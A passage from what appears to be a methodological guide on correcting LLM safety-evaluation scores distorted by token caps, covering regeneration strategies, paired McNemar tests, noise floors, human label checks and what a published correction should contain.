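In the example with 400 prompts, the model finished 340 responses and the cap cut off the other 60. The evaluator can continue the 60 from where they stopped, regenerate them from the beginning, or regenerate all 400.

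**Continuing each cut response** needs the fewest new tokens. The evaluator gives the model the original prompt and the tokens it has already written, and the model generates the rest. This also works with sampling, because the saved tokens are already a valid random draw.

It is difficult to give the model exactly the same sequence as before. Asking it to "continue" in a new user message changes the conversation, and the model may refuse, apologise or start again. Putting the partial text back through a chat template can add a closing token after it, marking the message as finished. Decoding the response to text and converting it back can change the tokens, especially if the cap fell in the middle of a word, and can lose the special token that opened a reasoning span. The saved token identifiers are the safest input, but many hosted services don't accept them.

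Comparing the server's count of prompt tokens with a local count of the intended request can reveal text added to the prompt by mistake. Xu and Chen began their study after an audit of earlier work used this comparison to find that the software had been sending each question's reference answer to the model as a previous assistant message. The difference between the two counts matched the length of the extra message. For a continued response, the server's count should equal the number of tokens in the original prompt plus the number in the saved response.

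Even an exact continuation can change some results. *SafeStart* includes a control in which the model generates an opening, stops, and then continues from the saved token identifiers. With the same unmodified model in both passes, the ASR differed from that of an uninterrupted run by at most 1.91 percentage points across nine comparisons. One difference was statistically significant (a fall of 1.48 points, p = 0.016). Nine independent tests would have up to a 37% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 with no real effect, so this is weak evidence of a problem. Such differences probably come from rounding, because the engine processes the saved tokens together when it restarts but originally computed them one at a time.

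Regenerating only the truncated responses is simple and works with most services. With greedy decoding, the new response normally begins with the same tokens as the old one, so the result is close to what continuing the old response would produce.

Regenerating only the truncated responses biases the ASR when outputs are sampled. Suppose that for each of 100 prompts a model has a 50% chance of giving a short refusal and a 50% chance of giving a long harmful answer, and that the cap cuts off every harmful answer. The first run gives about 50 refusals and 50 truncated responses. If the evaluator regenerates those 50 with a higher cap, about 25 will be refusals and 25 will be complete harmful answers. The final ASR is about 25%, although the model complies half of the time, because a prompt counts as a success only if the model gives a harmful answer in both runs.

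If the evaluator has updated the engine since the first run, the repaired set will also mix 340 responses from the old version with 60 from the new one. Pape and colleagues found that a change of engine alone can shift an ASR, so a re-run needs the same engine and version as the original.

**Regenerating everything** takes the most compute but produces all the responses under one configuration. Comparing the old and new versions of the 340 finished responses also shows how much labels change when there was no truncation to fix. This is the best choice when sampling was on and the log has no token identifiers. The extra compute is often less than it seems, because the finished responses are the shorter ones. If a full re-run takes too much compute, continuing from saved identifiers is usually better than selective regeneration. An evaluator who uses greedy decoding and can't continue the responses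 can regenerate the truncated ones and repeat a random sample of the others as a control.

### When the second attempt uses different settings

Xu and Chen tested a rescue configuration, which reruns only the truncated calls, with different settings. The first call has reasoning on and a cap of 512 tokens for the reasoning and answer combined. If it reaches the cap, a second call asks the same question with reasoning off and a cap of 1,500 tokens. They put together the rescue's results from full runs of both settings and checked them against real two-call sequences on 300 questions per model.

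They compared the rescue with the simpler alternative of turning reasoning off for every question, using four models and three sets of questions (ageing biology, general knowledge and school mathematics). In 9 of the 12 combinations, the simpler setting was not worse than the rescue by more than their margin of 5 points. Two of those nine give little evidence, because the cap had cut off every first call and so the rescue was the same as having reasoning off throughout.

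On the other three combinations, all using the mathematics set GSM8K, the rescue was more accurate by 8.9 points for SmolLM3-3B, 34.0 for Qwen3-14B and 34.2 for Intern-S1-mini. The study doesn't isolate the cause, but the rescue keeps the answers that a model finished with reasoning on, which turning reasoning off everywhere would discard.

A rescue can be a sensible design for a product, but its score mixes answers produced with and without reasoning, so it describes the two-step procedure rather than the model in either mode. This matters in a safety evaluation because a model may refuse different requests in the two modes. Measuring how the model behaves with reasoning on requires giving it enough tokens to finish reasoning.

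To see where a change in score comes from, Xu and Chen divide the questions into groups and write the change as

Δ = Δ_V + Δ_B + Δ_L

The first term covers questions for which only the new configuration gives a readable answer. Δ_B covers questions for which both configurations give one, and Δ_L covers questions for which only the old configuration does. Each term is the change in the number of correct answers within its group, divided by the total number of questions. Questions with no readable answer in either run add nothing, because they count as wrong in both.

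Turning reasoning off for SmolLM3-3B on GSM8K raised accuracy by 10.8 points compared with reasoning under the 512-token cap. Newly readable answers added 19.7 points. The model lost 3.6 points on questions it answered readably under both settings, and 5.3 points on questions it answered readably only with reasoning on.

For Intern-S1-mini, the same change lowered accuracy by 28.7 points, even though it made 273 of 527 answers readable for the first time. Those answers added only about 5.6 points, while lower accuracy on the 253 questions with readable answers in both runs subtracted 34.3 points. An evaluator who checked only that the missing answers had appeared would have judged the repair successful.

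The same division works for an ASR if the evaluator groups prompts by whether each response finished. If only the cap changed and decoding is greedy, almost all of the change in ASR should come from responses that were previously truncated. A large change among responses that finished in both runs suggests that something else changed too.

### Checking the new run

The first requirement is to change only one setting. Another of Xu and Chen's configurations changed two. It made the engine end the reasoning after 512 tokens, and it raised the total allowance from 512 to 2,012 tokens by allowing up to 1,500 more for the answer. Truncation fell by at least 5 points in 9 of 12 combinations, but Xu and Chen accept that the results show only the combined effect of the two changes.

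That configuration also introduced a new failure. After the forced end of its reasoning, SmolLM3-3B started another turn in 4,384 of 7,216 test calls. On the ageing questions, it still ended 42.4% of its responses on its own without giving a readable answer. A repair that removes cap hits can replace them with other failures, so the evaluator has to count every way a response can end.

The old responses should stay unchanged under their own version number. Zhou and colleagues kept their archived scores and stored the new runs separately, with token identifiers and stop events. They measured the effect of the EOS set only by comparing new runs with each other, because the new runs also differed from the old one in hardware and numerical precision.

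If the cap is the only change and decoding is greedy, the tokens of each truncated response should match the beginning of the new response, and responses that had already finished should be identical. The match may not be perfect. In *SafeStart*, two runs of the same unmodified Qwen model shared their first 40 characters in 1,304 of 1,416 responses (92%). In a smaller test by Zhou and colleagues, all 48 responses had exactly the same tokens whether they were generated one at a time or in batches of eight. That test ran on a CPU with a cap of only 32 tokens, so longer responses may well differ more.

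Different hardware can also cause mismatches. Xu and Chen ran one model on two types of graphics card with the same software and requests, and about 58% of the token sequences differed. However, the finish reason differed in only 72 of 36,080 calls, and no accuracy figure moved by more than one point. When they moved to another card of the same type, they repeated 900 calls for each model, and every token matched. A correct repair can therefore still produce mismatched text, but a mismatch is a reason to check whether the hardware or software has changed.

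The same judge should label both sets of responses, with the same version, instructions and input limit. If the original judge is no longer available, the evaluator has to relabel the old responses with the new judge. Otherwise the difference in ASR will reflect both the repair and the change of judge.

### Comparing the scores prompt by prompt

Suppose the cap in the 400-prompt example was 512 tokens and calibration raised it to 4,096. Using greedy decoding, the evaluator regenerates the 60 truncated responses, changing only the cap. All 60 now finish. The judge changes its label from not harmful to harmful for 19 of 57 responses, and from harmful to not harmful for 1 of the other 3.

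The number of harmful responses rises from 37 to 55, and the ASR from 9.25% to 13.75%. The developer who releases only models below 10% would have released this one based on the original score. The judge now labels 21 of the responses to the 60 prompts harmful (35%), compared with 10% of the responses that had finished in the first run. Dropping the truncated responses had therefore also understated the ASR.

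Because both scores come from the same prompts, the evaluator can compare them with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts whose label changed. If the re-run made no systematic difference, each change would be equally likely to go up or down, like the toss of a coin. With b changes to harmful and c changes back, the exact two-sided p-value for unequal counts is

p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,m)] / 2ⁿ

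where n = b + c, m is the smaller of b and c, and C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Here n is 20 and m is 1, so p = 2 × (1 + 20) / 1,048,576, or about 0.00004. A change this lopsided would be very unlikely if the labels were moving at random. An approximate 95% interval for the increase of 4.5 points is 2.4 to 6.6 points.

Treating the two runs as unrelated samples would waste most of this information. A standard comparison of 37 out of 400 with 55 out of 400 gives a p-value of about 0.046, just below the usual threshold. That test allows for the possibility that one run had harder prompts, which can't be true here.

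McNemar's test assumes that the prompts are independent. If the 400 prompts were ten variations on each of 40 requests, a single change in behaviour could flip ten labels at once, and the p-value would be too small. Zhou and colleagues handle this by resampling whole tasks with all their variations, and the evaluator could resample requests in the same way.

### Measuring the noise floor

Some labels change between runs even when nothing has been repaired. The noise floor is the change in a score between repeated runs of the same configuration. Without measuring it, the evaluator can't tell how much of the 4.5-point difference is due to the cap.

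In the example, the evaluator also reruns the other 340 prompts under the new cap. Their original responses had finished within 512 tokens, so the higher cap shouldn't affect them. Four labels change to harmful and three change from harmful to not harmful. The p-value is 1, and the net change is one prompt, or 0.25 percentage points of the overall ASR.

The table combines this control with the division into groups:

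| Group | Changed to harmful | Changed to not harmful | Effect on the ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 truncated in the first run | 19 | 1 | +4.5 points |
| 340 finished in both runs | 4 | 3 | +0.25 points |

About 2% of labels changed in the control group. If the labels for the 60 prompts with truncated outputs had changed at that rate, the evaluator would have seen about one change instead of 20. The repair is by far the best explanation for the other changes.

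The control also gives the result of a full re-run, 56 harmful responses out of 400, or 14.0%. Before seeing the labels, the evaluator should decide whether to use this as the corrected score or the 13.75% from replacing only the truncated responses. Either is defensible, but choosing afterwards lets the evaluator pick the more flattering figure.

*SafeStart* reports a measurement of the noise floor for safety scores on a much larger scale. The researchers reran seven unmodified models four times each with the prompts in a different order, using 472 harmful requests presented in three ways. Reordering changes which prompts the engine processes together, which can alter rounding. This gave 84 comparisons with the first runs.

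The largest net change in ASR was 2.75 percentage points, or 13 of the 472 prompts. McNemar's test gave a p-value below 0.05 in 4 of the 84 comparisons, close to the 4.2 expected by chance. In the most variable comparison, 12.5% of the labels changed, but most of the changes cancelled out.

*SafeStart* uses the word "truncation" for running fewer experts, not for cutting off text. These reruns had no experts removed, so they measure ordinary variation between runs. That variation can exceed 2.75 points. The largest net change was 3.39 points with the HarmBench classifier as the judge instead of Llama Guard 3. For DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a model added later, one rerun came out 3.60 points below the first run.

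All four reruns of that model scored 1.48 to 3.60 points lower than its first run, so the first run was probably unusually high. Reducing the active experts from six to four raised the ASR by 1.23 points compared with the average of all five runs, but would have appeared to lower it by about 0.6 points compared with the first run alone. Repeating the baseline is worthwhile when the expected effect is only a few points.

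A small net change in ASR can also hide a real change in the model's behaviour. With three of four experts active, Qwen1.5-MoE had the same ASR on plainly worded requests as before, 7.63%, but 28 labels had changed, 14 to harmful and 14 to not harmful, compared with 9 in an ordinary rerun. Reporting the number of changes in each direction lets readers see this shift.

The noise floor can be above zero even with greedy decoding. When Pape and colleagues processed one prompt at a time, most engines gave the same score with every random seed. But Qwen3 Thinking 30B, run with vLLM, averaged 69.28% on the science benchmark GPQA, with a reported spread of 2.56 points. The noise floor depends on the engine, the model and the length of the responses, so the evaluator has to measure it on the configuration that produced the score.

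### Having people check the changed labels

McNemar's test shows that labels changed in one direction, but the judge may have changed them for the wrong reason. Reading both responses to each prompt whose label changed is a way to check. In the example, there are 27 such prompts, so one or two people can read all 54 responses in a day.

The checks in *SafeStart* suggest this is worth doing. Two annotators labelled 587 responses without knowing which version of the model produced them. The sample included both responses to every prompt whose label had changed in one set of tests on two models. The annotators agreed on 97.3% of the responses.

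The annotators' labels confirmed the direction of the changes but not always their size. Qwen1.5-MoE's ASR rose 18.4 points by Llama Guard 3's labels when the model ran with fewer experts. The annotators found a rise of 13.6 points when they counted only clearly harmful responses, and 17.0 when they also counted partial compliance. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the rise was 6.6 points by the judge's labels but only 2.5 by the annotators' stricter count, and the smaller rise was not statistically significant. Much of the difference came from partial answers that the judge labelled harmful.

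A re-run after truncation is harder to check blind, because a response that breaks off mid-sentence shows which run it came from. The evaluator can at least mix the two versions in random order, show them separately, and hide the judge's labels. Adding pairs whose label did not change keeps annotators from assuming that the judge newly labelled every long response harmful. These pairs also let the evaluator check for cases where the judge was wrong in both runs.

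The release decision in the example would stay the same even after a fair number of corrections. To bring the ASR below 10%, the annotators would have to reject 16 of the 55 harmful labels without finding any harmful responses that the judge had missed.

### What to publish in a correction

A correction should let readers recalculate the new score and judge whether the repair explains the difference. It needs to contain:

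- the old score and the new one, with the fault and the setting that changed
- the number of responses in each stopping class before and after the repair
- the method of the re-run, and how many old responses remain in the corrected set
- the number of labels that changed in each direction, separately for truncated and finished responses
- the noise floor and the number of repeated runs behind it
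- the versions of the model, engine and judge, and the results of the human check
- any responses that still did not finish, with bounds on the score

For the example, the main statement could be short: "The published ASR of 9.25% came from a run in which a 512-token cap cut off 60 of 400 responses. With a cap of 4,096 tokens and no other change, all 60 finished. Nineteen of their labels changed to harmful and one to not harmful, so the corrected ASR is 13.75%. Repeating the other 340 prompts changed four labels to harmful and three to not harmful."

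If the original score appeared in a comparison of several models, the evaluator has to check all of them for the same fault and rerun those it affected. Correcting only one model would mean comparing its complete responses with truncated ones from the others, which could make the ranking less accurate than before.

The old results should stay available next to the new ones. *SafeStart* reports both the original and the repeated measurements for some speed tests that a fault in its own software had slowed, so readers can see that in one test its method kept 64% of a speed gain, up from the 59% first measured.

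Responses from a safety evaluation are harder to publish because many contain harmful instructions. *SafeStart* plans to release the prompt identifier, label and text hash (a short code that changes if the text does) for each response, and to share the responses only on request for research. Anyone with the identifiers and labels from both runs can repeat the paired test without seeing the harmful text.

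An old score may be impossible to correct if the log has no finish reasons or token identifiers. A new run can replace the score but can't show how much of the old one was due to truncation. The correction should state this and withdraw the old score rather than estimate what it would have been without truncation.
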